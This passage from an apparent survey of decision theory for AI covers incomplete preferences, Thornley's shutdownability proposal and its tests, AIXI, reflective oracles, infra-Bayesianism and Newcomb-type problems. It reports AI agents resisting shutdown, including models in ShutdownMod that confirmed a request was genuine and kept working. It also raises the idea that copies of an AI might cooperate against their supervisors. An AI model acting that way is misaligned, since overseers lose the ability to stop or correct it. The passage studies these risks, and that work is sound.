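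Petersen replies that a single agent with incomplete preferences needn't contain members who bargain, and that an agent following Dynamic Strong Maximality passes up no sure gain that a contract could secure. In the example with two kinds of offer, an agent that compares whole plans would accept every offer, because accepting them all is better on both of its utility scales than refusing them all. It gets the benefit through foresight, without changing its preferences. However, it will act just as the contracting committee does on the offers it has foreseen.

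One can also deny that the contract is an improvement by appealing to Negative Dominance, a principle requiring that if an agent prefers one gamble to another, it must prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. Agreeing to accept a single offer violates this principle. The possible results are (+3, −1) and (−1, +3), and the committee prefers neither to (0, 0), because one member loses in each. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes, Negative Dominance conflicts with the independence axiom. An agent that rejects the contract on these grounds must therefore give up independence. The objection is much weaker when there are many offers, because after 20 of them there is about a 96% chance that both members are ahead.

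### Using incomplete preferences to allow shutdown

Wentworth and Lorell wrote their reply because Thornley had found a use for preferential gaps in AI safety. People may want to switch off an AI system that has turned out to have the wrong goals. Soares and colleagues showed in 2015, and Thornley in a later theorem, that an agent with complete preferences will rarely be neutral about being switched off. It may be indifferent between a short life and a long one, but then the slightest improvement to the long one gives it a reason to resist shutdown, and the slightest improvement to the short one gives it a reason to seek shutdown. An agent with a preferential gap between the two would still have no preference after such changes.

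Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is roughly the whole life of an agent up to its shutdown. Such an agent might prefer earning its user more money to earning less within a given time, but no sum of money would make it prefer a long life to a short one. Thornley first called the idea the Incomplete Preferences Proposal, in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), and Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) gives the fullest statement of it.

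An agent with no preference between running for different lengths of time would choose between them at random, and random resistance to shutdown is still a safety problem. Thornley answers that a competent agent is never certain how long it will run. Each length keeps some probability whatever the agent does, so it is choosing between gambles. An agent with no preference between several results has no reason to give anything up to make one of them more likely, just as someone who likes every flavour on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel equally has no reason to bribe the owner to fix the spin.

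Suppose training has gone wrong and the agent cares only about paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90% chance of stopping early with 1 paperclip and a 10% chance of stopping later with 3. Resisting uses up one paperclip but reverses the odds, giving a 10% chance of stopping early with 0 and a 90% chance of stopping later with 2. An ordinary maximizer resists because it gets 1.8 paperclips on average instead of 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each stopping time. Allowing shutdown gives 1 instead of 0 if it stops early and 3 instead of 2 if it stops later, so it allows shutdown. The argument works whatever the agent wants, but only when resisting uses up something it values.

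An agent with incomplete preferences may later complete them. In a comment on Petersen's post, Wentworth objected that it hardly matters how many plans an agent finds acceptable at the outset, because once it has picked one, it may act like an agent with complete preferences and stop its operators from interfering. In the 2025 paper, Thornley accepts that the agent's preferences will be complete in deployment. Under some further conditions, it maximizes expected utility as if it were certain that it could not affect when it will be shut down. It is then a unified agent again, but its single ranking gives no weight to its own survival. The proposal's safety therefore depends on how the preferences become complete, and a contract of the kind Wentworth and Lorell describe could complete them in an unsafe way.

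### Tests of the proposal

The training method gives an agent less reward each time it repeats a trajectory length, and hides from it which lengths it has chosen before. The agent can't deliberately alternate between lengths, so its best policy is to choose one at random and then do as well as possible within it. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) used this method to train simple agents to collect coins in small grids, and the agents learned to do both.

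In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) moved on to neural networks. In grids not seen in training, their networks collected about 74% of the coins available for the length the networks had chosen, compared with 64% to 67% for networks with ordinary training. The researchers had not expected an improvement, and suspect that random choice keeps a network from overfitting to its training grids.

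They also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on written choices between shorter and longer tasks. Training reduced the probability that Qwen gave to the longer task from 99.5% to 49%. A harder test used a kind of question absent from training. In one example, a model drafting a mayor's speech could raise its chance of a late shutdown from 40% to 70%, but doing so would lower the draft's score by one point whether shutdown came early or late. After training, the average probability of interfering with shutdown in this way fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama.

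The drop is in the predicted direction, but the theory requires a drop to zero. A model that answered by sampling from these probabilities would still interfere in roughly a quarter of cases. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also reports that Llama overgeneralized, becoming reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have raised its score at every length. The choices were also hypothetical, and the models were far weaker than the ones that worry Thornley.

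In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that even if agents can be made neutral about how long they run, they may lose too much as a result. Suppose an agent can run for two steps, or press a button and run for five. A neutral agent presses the button half the time, however many more coins it could collect in the longer run, so there is no limit to how much it may lose. Thorstad is right about the loss, but it is hard to see how to avoid it, because an agent that extends its run whenever more time is valuable has the same reason to resist shutdown.

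Thorstad also doubts that the problem is severe enough to justify the drawbacks of the solution. Thornley's theorem describes what an agent would choose if nobody had communicated with it. A request to shut down is evidence that something is going wrong, and an agent that cares at all about human preferences should take it seriously, much as Thorstad's dog drops what it is eating when told to. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserted shutdown requests into the work of seven language models and gave the models a tool for checking that a request was authentic. No model complied in every scenario, and one resisted in 11.7% of cases on a set of command-line tasks. Some agents confirmed that the request was genuine but carried on, saying they had work to finish. Thorstad has in mind cases where the agent's work threatens a catastrophe, and none of this work did, so the models might have complied more often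 with a more alarming request.

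## AIXI and agents that model themselves

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes an agent's beliefs about the world as given. AIXI, which Hutter defined in 2000, also specifies how the agent forms them. The agent starts with a fixed rule for how plausible each possible world is and learns everything else from experience. Because the definition specifies the agent almost completely, researchers can prove exactly what happens when they try to make such an agent part of its own world.

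### How AIXI chooses an action

In each cycle, AIXI takes an action and its environment responds with a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a number called the reward. As *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) explains, AIXI tries to maximize its total reward up to some final cycle m. Reward takes the place of utility and comes from outside the agent.

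AIXI does not know its environment, so it considers every computer program that could be producing its percepts. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), which means that each extra bit halves the weight. Ray Solomonoff proposed this universal prior in the 1960s, and it makes precise the old advice to prefer simple explanations. Whenever a percept arrives, AIXI drops the programs that would have output something else. In cycle k it takes the action

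aₖ = argmax[aₖ] Σ[eₖ] max[aₖ₊₁] Σ[eₖ₊₁] … max[aₘ] Σ[eₘ] (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ[q] 2^(−ℓ(q))

where a stands for an action, e for a percept and r for the reward in it, and the brackets show what each operation ranges over. The last sum adds the weights of all the programs that would output the percepts e₁ to eₘ in response to the actions a₁ to aₘ, so it measures how likely that future is. The term before it is the reward AIXI would collect in that future. The alternating sums and maxima represent planning. AIXI averages over percepts because it can't choose them, and takes the maximum over its own later actions because it can.

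Suppose that only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen so far, one 3 bits long and the other 5 bits long. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 after dividing by the total. Under the first program, action a gives a reward of 1 and action b gives 0. Under the second, a gives 0 and b gives 3. With one cycle left, a has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and b has an expected reward of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so AIXI takes a.

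With two cycles left, the first reward also shows which program is right. If AIXI starts with a and receives 1, it takes a again. If it receives 0, it switches to b and gets 3. Starting with a therefore has an expected total reward of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2, while a fixed plan to take a twice has only 1.6. Starting with b has 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2. AIXI needs no separate rule for when to explore, because its formula already includes the later reward it can gain by using what it learns.

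### What researchers have proved about AIXI

AIXI is optimal on average. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Another agent may do better in any particular environment. Shane Legg and Hutter turned this average into a measure of machine intelligence, on which AIXI has the highest possible score by definition.

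*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) adds that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. This is a weak claim. It holds for every policy, however foolish, since for any action a policy takes, some computable environment rewards only that action. Shah similarly points out that a robot that only twitches is a perfect maximizer of some utility function.

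The results about prediction are much stronger. If the true environment is one of AIXI's hypotheses, AIXI's forecasts of what will follow from its own behaviour converge to the truth. The expected total error over an unlimited future, measured in bits of surprise, is at most the length of the environment's shortest description, even if the environment keeps changing.

But good forecasts don't guarantee good actions. According to *2006* (2007), an essay on the history and prospects of AI, Hutter proved that an agent of this type eventually earns as much on average as one that knew the environment from the start, provided that a single policy can achieve this in every environment under consideration. The set of all computable environments doesn't meet this condition. For example, an agent might have to choose between two doors, one leading to a reward of 1 in every later cycle and the other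 to no reward ever again. In a second environment the doors are swapped, so no policy can do well in both.

AIXI's behaviour also depends on the prior. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* presents the universal prior as a replacement for the unknown true probabilities of environments. But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and the theory does not specify a language. If another language shortened the second program in the example from 5 bits to 4, the weights would become 2/3 and 1/3. Action b would then be worth 1 and action a 0.67, so AIXI would take b.

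A system that only predicts makes a limited number of extra errors if its language is an unlucky choice, because new data keep correcting its predictions. An agent's actions, however, affect which data it gets. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per cycle by sitting still. It gives a weight of 0.6 to a world where moving ends all reward forever, and 0.4 to a world where moving earns 1 per cycle. Moving is worth 0.4 per cycle on average, so the agent sits still. Both worlds predict the same percepts for an agent that sits still, so the weights never change and the agent never learns which world it is in. Leike and Hutter described such "dogmatic beliefs" in 2015, showing that a perfectly rational learner can stay stuck in a bad policy solely because of its starting assumptions.

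### Putting AIXI inside its world

No computer can run AIXI. Weighing a program, as AIXI must, requires knowing what that program would output, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that has not yet produced its next bit ever will. A version of AIXI that chooses actions within some small margin of the best is limit-computable, which means that a computer could produce a series of guesses that converge on the right answer, although nobody could tell how close the latest guess was. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* called AIXI itself limit-computable, but later work showed that it is not.

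AIXI's hypotheses are all programs that a computer can run. AIXI itself is not computable, so none of its hypotheses describes it. If a second AIXI is in the same environment, the true environment lies outside the first one's hypotheses, and the theorem about prediction no longer applies. Restricting AIXI to short, fast programs makes it computable but doesn't solve this problem. An agent that runs every program up to some limit has to do more work than any one of them, so its own computation exceeds the limit.

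AIXI also has no adequate notion of its own destruction. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a dualistic agent like AIXI treats its policy as something that nothing in the environment can overwrite. AIXI's formula takes a maximum over actions in every later cycle, which amounts to assuming that AIXI will still pick the best action then, whatever has happened in between. If the delivery robot were an AIXI, it could learn that roads flood and that water ruins electronics. It could even consider a program that stops sending rewards after a flood. But none of its hypotheses could describe water reaching the computer that calculates its actions and changing what that computer does. It couldn't learn this from experience either, because the first flood to reach that computer would destroy it.

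In 2012 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a much more radical model, in which the agent is only a collection of bits inside the computation that runs the universe. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem that arises because an agent is part of the world, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little about the agent. Most later work has kept more of AIXI's structure and tried to fix one failure at a time.

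### Reflective oracles and the grain of truth

The first repair concerns worlds that contain other agents. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied repeated games in which each player updates beliefs about the others and plays the best response to those beliefs. They proved that the players learn to predict each other if every player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to what the others will actually do. Their play then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

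The grain-of-truth condition is very hard to satisfy for a large set of strategies. Suppose each of two players has a list of strategies the other might use. The first player's best response to those beliefs may not be on the second player's list. If the second player adds it, the second player's beliefs change, and their best response may change too. The first player must then add that new response, and this process may never end. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a rich set of strategies that already contains the best responses to beliefs about that same set. For two decades, most of the results were proofs that various attempts could not work.

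In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano showed how an agent can reason about programs as powerful as itself by using a reflective oracle. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?", where the program may itself consult the same oracle. An agent can ask whether its opponent will cooperate with a probability above 1/2, then above 3/4 or 1/4 depending on the answer, and continue until it knows the probability as precisely as it needs.

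A reflective oracle reports whether a program's probability of outputting 1 is greater than a given number p, and it may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. This randomness prevents contradictions when a program queries the oracle about itself. Suppose a program queries whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so its probability is exactly 1/2 and a random answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that one oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

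The oracle's randomness also resolves the case of two players who try to outguess each other. Each shows one side of a coin, and the first wins if the coins match while the second wins if they differ. The first shows heads if the second is more likely than not to show heads, and the second does the reverse. If the first were certain to show heads, the second would show tails, and the first would then prefer tails. The only consistent solution is that both show heads half the time, which is also the game's Nash equilibrium. This randomness comes from the oracle, not from a decision by either player to randomize.

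Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) used reflective oracles to build a set of environments, some of which contain other agents of the same type. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) report in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the earlier paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they give a solution. Their set contains every computable strategy and the best responses for every reasonable prior over the set. When the players know the rules of a repeated game, their play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

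For players who don't know the game either, Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling. Each player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true, so it tries actions that its best guess would rule out. These players also converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable game.

All these strategies are limit-computable. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this makes the version of AIXI built on reflective oracles easier to approximate than the original, because a program could run for any length of time and tend to improve its answer. They say its main weakness is that the agents still have unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what the theory implies about an agent that improves itself. The agents also share an oracle. When several sets of mutual expectations would be consistent, the oracle has already selected one for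 everybody, so the theory assumes part of the coordination that real agents would have to achieve.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

An agent that can reason about others may have no beliefs about itself. Elliot Catt and colleagues, including Hutter, addressed this in 2023 with Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future behaviour. It has one set of weighted hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. To choose an action, it looks only one step ahead and estimates how much reward would follow if it took each action now and afterwards behaved as its self-model predicts.

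Self-AIXI saves a great deal of planning by predicting its own future choices, and those choices can improve with practice. At first, they reflect one step of planning. Once the self-model learns to predict them, the agent adds another step on top of that prediction, and the result resembles two steps of planning, then three. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI's performance under certain conditions, one of which is that the agent's hypotheses about its own policy include the policy it really follows. They did not show how to meet this condition, but Wyeth and colleagues later did, using reflective oracles.

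Another condition limits how much worse the self-model may do after an unusual action than after a typical one. Catt and colleagues conjectured that every reasonable set of hypotheses would satisfy it. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) disproved this in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. For some choices of programming language, they found a computable environment in which an agent that looks ahead any fixed number of steps never learns to act optimally.

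An agent's model of itself can keep it from choosing a better plan. Suppose an agent repeatedly gets two moves in a corridor. Standing still earns a reward of 1 per move, and stepping left twice earns 10 in total. The agent gives itself only a 5% chance of taking the second step after the first, and turning back earns nothing. It therefore values the first step at 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and standing still twice at 2. The agent stands still, so it never learns what it would do after a first step left. AIXI would plan both steps and earn 10. Meulemans and colleagues proved that the failure disappears if the agent keeps extending its planning horizon without limit.

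Self-AIXI uses its actions only to update its beliefs about its own policy, and its percepts only to update its beliefs about its environment. If the environment contains a copy of the agent, the agent therefore doesn't use its own actions to predict what the copy will do, even though they are the best evidence it has.

### One model of the agent and its world

The obvious remedy is to use a single universal prior for the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. They considered an environment that returns each action as the reward, 0 for 0 and 1 for 1. AIXI can learn this simple rule, but they proved that for some infinite sequences of actions the joint model never learns it properly. The joint model predicts the actions as well as the percepts, and actions that no program can generate spoil its predictions of both.

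The result is a worst case, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence of actions. The failure also depends on the model's probabilities adding up to less than 1, which happens because some programs stop without any output. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 is enough to make the model learn every deterministic environment.

Meulemans and colleagues, a team at Google that includes Hutter, build their theory around a joint model but give it access to an oracle. Each hypothesis, called a universe, is a program that generates the agent's actions and percepts together. The agent updates its weights on these hypotheses after each action and each percept. An action can therefore change what the agent expects from the rest of the world, even if the action has no causal effect there.

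The agents can use either the reflective oracle or a new oracle that answers questions about the predictions of an agent's own joint model, which is an average over programs that can consult the new oracle. The new oracle provably exists and handles programs that never halt more naturally than the reflective oracle does. But it requires all agents to share one prior, and they can consult it only a limited number of times per action, so they can plan only a finite number of steps ahead. With either oracle, the agents' hypotheses include a universe that contains such agents, and their predictions of themselves and each other converge to the truth.

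This adds the agent's actions to its model of the world, but only partly solves the problem of destruction. A universe can now include an accident after which the agent behaves differently. The version with an unlimited planning horizon ignores those predictions when it chooses an action, and still assumes that it will pick the best action in every later cycle. The versions with a finite horizon use the self-model for everything beyond that horizon, so they could in principle account for damage to themselves.

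### Cooperation between similar agents

The prisoner's dilemma shows the clearest consequence of a joint model. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other agent does, an agent gets 1 more by defecting. But if the two agents are exact copies, they will make the same choice, so each gets 2 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting.

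Meulemans and colleagues analyse a pair of identical agents that play repeatedly but care only about the current round, so they have no reason to fear retaliation. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each initially assigns probability α to this, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from the same prior. With these payoffs, cooperating earns 1 more than defecting against a copy and 1 less against an independent agent, so an agent cooperates once it is more than 50% confident that it faces a copy.

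Suppose the prior probability α that the other agent is a copy is 0.2. The agents begin by defecting, and since they are identical, they always act the same way. Their mutual defection is evidence that they are copies, because it requires only one policy to defect if they are copies and two separate policies to defect if they are not. Suppose that a policy drawn from the prior has a 33% chance of defecting in the first two rounds and a 21% chance of defecting in the first three. After two rounds, the probability that the other agent is a copy is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.33), or about 43%. After three rounds it is about 54%, and both agents cooperate from then on.

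A lower α can prevent cooperation altogether. If the prior gives a 10% chance to policies that would go on defecting forever, α must be above 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, for the agents to cooperate. Below that, they defect in every round, even though they are identical and their predictions become perfect. Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favours a high α, because the description of a universe with two copies of one agent is about half as long as that of a universe with two unrelated agents of the same complexity. They also prove that the universal prior always links an agent's policy to its environment to some degree, whichever programming language is used to define the prior.

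It is less clear how far this extends to agents that are similar but not identical. In general, the theorem shows that these agents converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best according to its beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. In a repeated game where everyone sees all the moves and starts from the same prior, the result is an equilibrium under a shared standard for judging what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Outside such games, the theorem alone rules out very little. Any set of deterministic policies, including terrible ones, is an equilibrium under some beliefs, because an agent can be wrong forever about actions it never tries.

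A dualistic agent can also learn to cooperate with its copy if it starts out confident enough that the environment imitates its actions. It would be wrong about the causes but would behave like an agent that uses the joint model. The joint model gives an agent a better reason to expect its copy to act as it does. Agents that use it treat their own choice as evidence of what the other will do, and whether a rational agent should do so is the central dispute about Newcomb-type choices. The agents in these results also pursue their own rewards, so copies of one AI system might use the same reasoning to cooperate against the people who supervise them.

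### When the true world is not among the hypotheses

Reflective oracles keep the true environment among an agent's hypotheses by making the set of hypotheses enormous. A real agent cannot represent that many, so its hypotheses will almost certainly omit the true environment, and Bayesian updating can then make it confident in a false hypothesis.

Suppose the delivery robot's bridge is open 55% of the time, but the robot considers only two hypotheses, 20% and 80%. After 100 trips on which it finds the bridge open 55 times, the evidence favours 80% over 20% by a factor of 4^10, or about a million. The robot is now almost certain that the short road is worth 0.8, and more data will only make it more certain. The short road is really worth 0.55, so the robot should take the long road, which is worth 0.7.

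Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to deal with this problem. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, and the agent assigns no probabilities to the members. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. The agent values each policy by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set, and picks the policy with the highest value. If the robot's hypothesis is that the bridge is open between 50% and 90% of the time, it values the short road at 0.5 and takes the long one. This hypothesis can be true even though it leaves out almost everything about the bridge, so the agent no longer needs an exact model of the world among its hypotheses, only a correct partial description.

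An infra-Bayesian agent can rank all its options, but it does not maximize expected utility. Suppose the robot knows nothing about the bridge. A bet that pays 1 if the bridge is closed is worth 0 in the worst case, so the robot prefers a certain 0.1. If each option is then mixed equally with a bet that pays 1 if the bridge is open, the mixture containing the certain 0.1 is worth 0.05 in the worst case, while the mixture of the two bets is worth 0.5 whether the bridge is open or closed. The robot's preference reverses, which violates the independence axiom.

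Worst-case reasoning can also make an agent abandon its own plans. Suppose a customer may be waiting at the depot. If so, the robot hands over the parcel at once and gets 1. If not, it must choose between the short road, which yields 1 if the bridge is open, and a long road that now yields 0.4. Under one distribution, there is a 50% chance that the customer is waiting, a 10% chance that the customer is absent and the bridge is open, and a 40% chance that the customer is absent and the bridge is closed. Under the other, the customer is never there and the bridge has a 50% chance of being open.

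| Plan if the customer is absent | First distribution | Second distribution | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short road | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Long road | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The best plan is to take the short road. But if the robot finds no customer and updates each distribution by Bayes' rule, the chance that the bridge is open becomes 20% under the first distribution and stays at 50% under the second. The short road is now worth 0.2 in the worst case and the long road 0.4, so the robot switches to the long road.

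The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by keeping track of the reward on branches that did not happen. Each member of the set consists of a probability distribution scaled by λ and a constant b. Under that member, the value of a reward function f is λE[f] + b, where E[f] is the expected reward. When the robot finds no customer, the update adds the 0.5 that it would have earned from meeting one to b for the first distribution. The totals in the table stay the same, so the robot takes the short road as planned. If the set has only one member, the update gives the same results as Bayes' rule.

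Most work on the theory has been mathematical, covering what such agents can learn and how much they lose while learning. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. In one test the agent chose between two levers. The first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8, and the probabilities could change at every step. The agent always pulled the second lever, which guaranteed it at least 0.4 on average, and would have done so even if the first had paid better every time. The comparison with Bayesian agents favored it, because those agents started out certain of one extreme case. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have pulled the second lever.

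A more informative experiment gave the agent two levers. One gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent had to find out which was which. In risky worlds, the better lever also had a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The Bayesian agents assigned a probability to being in a risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent did not. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the world it is in.

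| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Median regret | Rate of catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well in risky worlds as a Bayesian with the right prior, and far better than one with the wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times that of a well-informed Bayesian because it kept avoiding a danger that was rarely present. The agent also solved a small Newcomb-type problem correctly when the researchers gave it a full description of it. All these problems have few outcomes and no changing state, and Aryal and colleagues do not resolve how to apply the method to long sequences of decisions or to neural networks.

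## Choosing when the agent is part of the world

The delivery robot compares what would happen if it took the short road with what would happen if it took the long one. To do this, it needs a function f that gives a result for every action, so that it can pick the action a with the highest f(a). Alexei's video game is such a function. Emmy is part of her world, so a complete description of it already includes what she will do. If she can work out her own behaviour, she has to compare the action she will take with others that she can prove she won't take. A statement of what would happen if she took one of those other actions is a counterfactual. When taking that action is logically impossible, researchers call the statement a logical counterfactual, and they don't agree on what would make it true.

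### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with a very easy choice. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. The agent A and its world U are both short programs, and each can refer to the other's code:

```
Agent A
1  Spend a fixed time searching for proofs of sentences of the form
   "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y"
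   where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10
2  If a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, take 5
3  Otherwise, take 10

World U
4  If A = 10, output 10
5  If A = 5, output 5
```

If the search is long enough, the agent takes $5. This is surprising because the bills are worth their face value, so we would expect the search to fail and the agent to take $10 on line 3.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. If the system can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. In symbols, with □P for "P is provable", the theorem is □(□P → P) → □P. We might have hoped that a system could prove its own reliability for every P, but by this theorem it can do so only for statements it can prove anyway. (This also limits how far an agent can trust its own future proofs.)

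Now let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. With enough time, the search on line 1 finds a proof.
2. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent takes $5 on line 2.
3. The world then outputs 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The second half is true as well. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false, and A is not 10.
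5. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can carry out this argument itself, and by Löb's theorem it can therefore prove P.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The sentence the agent proves, "if A = 10 then U = 0", is true, but only because the agent leaves the $10 bill on the table. The agent's mistake is to treat the sentence as information about what the bill is worth. Thinking for longer doesn't help, since the sentence stays true as long as the agent acts on it.

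The default on line 3 makes the example look rigged. We could instead have the agent accept the first proof it finds about the results of both actions and take the action with the better result. If it looks for short proofs first, it takes the $10, because this world is so simple that the genuine proof is short. If we replace the world with a complicated program that does the same thing, the genuine proof gets longer, while the spurious one barely changes because it bypasses the world's code. The agent may then find the spurious proof first.

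### Dividing by zero

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs has a similar problem. To value an action A, it needs the probability of each result B given A:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

If the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, both numbers on the right are 0, and 0/0 has no value. Standard probability theory makes this hard to avoid because it assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, so an agent that knows its own code also knows what it will do. A realistic agent has logical uncertainty, meaning it may be unsure what follows from facts it already knows. For example, it may know the definition of pi but not a digit it hasn't computed. But it might still work out its choice before making it. Even the ideal agent of Meulemans and colleagues, which ignores its self-model when it chooses, has to give every option a nonzero probability, or the comparison is undefined.

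One proposed fix relies on the fact that no machine can be certain about its own hardware. Suppose the delivery robot always turns left at a junction, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Turning right now has a nonzero probability, so the division works. But a robot with damaged circuits would probably crash, so the robot concludes that turning right leads to crashes. It may keep turning left for this reason alone, even if the road on the right is better. Uncertainty doesn't remove spurious proofs either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still be misled by a spurious proof when it reasons about that case.

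A better fix is epsilon-exploration, which makes the agent take every action with some small probability and learn from the results. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent should take a different action whenever it is too sure which one it will take. If the agent faces similar choices often enough, it can learn what its actions lead to.

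But an unpredictable action can have different results from the same action taken as a regular policy. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer may not foresee a rare, random theft, or may not think it worth punishing, so the agent learns from exploring that stealing is profitable. If it then adopts stealing as a policy, the interviewer will see this in the code and won't hire it.

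People seem to manage without any of these devices. Someone sure to take the $10 may think "I'd have to be blind to take the $5", which is an odd prediction, but they still expect the $5 to be worth less. A designer outside the problem can also find the answer easily by trying different agents in it and comparing the results. An agent inside the problem can't do this, so it needs a rule for imagining its alternatives.

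### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

Philosophers have argued about such rules since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

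Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare three rules, all of which maximize an expected value V but imagine the alternatives differently:

- An evidential agent maximizes E[V | a], the value it would expect on learning that it had taken action a.
- A causal agent maximizes E[V | do(a)]. The "do" operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets the action to a and changes only what the action causes.
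- A functional agent maximizes E[V | do(F = a)], where F is the output of its decision procedure. Whatever depends on that output changes too, including an accurate prediction of it.

For the evidential agent, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore takes one box, as it would with any predictor that was right more than 50.05% of the time. The causal agent reasons that its choice can't change what is already in the box. If the box is full with probability p, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. The causal agent therefore takes both, and usually leaves with $1,000 because the predictor usually foresees this. The functional agent calculates the same values as the evidential agent because the prediction depends on the output of its decision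 procedure.

The evidential rule has trouble in a second case, the smoking lesion. In an imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. The chance of cancer is 99% with the lesion and 1% without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding death from cancer is worth $1,000,000. Suppose that 80% of smokers have the lesion and 20% of non-smokers do. An evidential agent that knows only this values smoking at $207,000 and abstaining at $794,000, so it abstains, although abstaining doesn't lower its risk of cancer. The causal and functional agents both smoke. Some evidential theorists reply that the agent can already feel its urge to smoke, so its choice gives it no new evidence about the lesion. An agent that reasons this way smokes, but the same kind of reasoning makes it take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

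Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent should take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem. They argue that the two cases differ even for a causal agent, which would want to commit in advance to taking one box but not to abstaining from smoking. Committing to one box before the prediction would cause the predictor to fill the box, while committing not to smoke could not remove the lesion.

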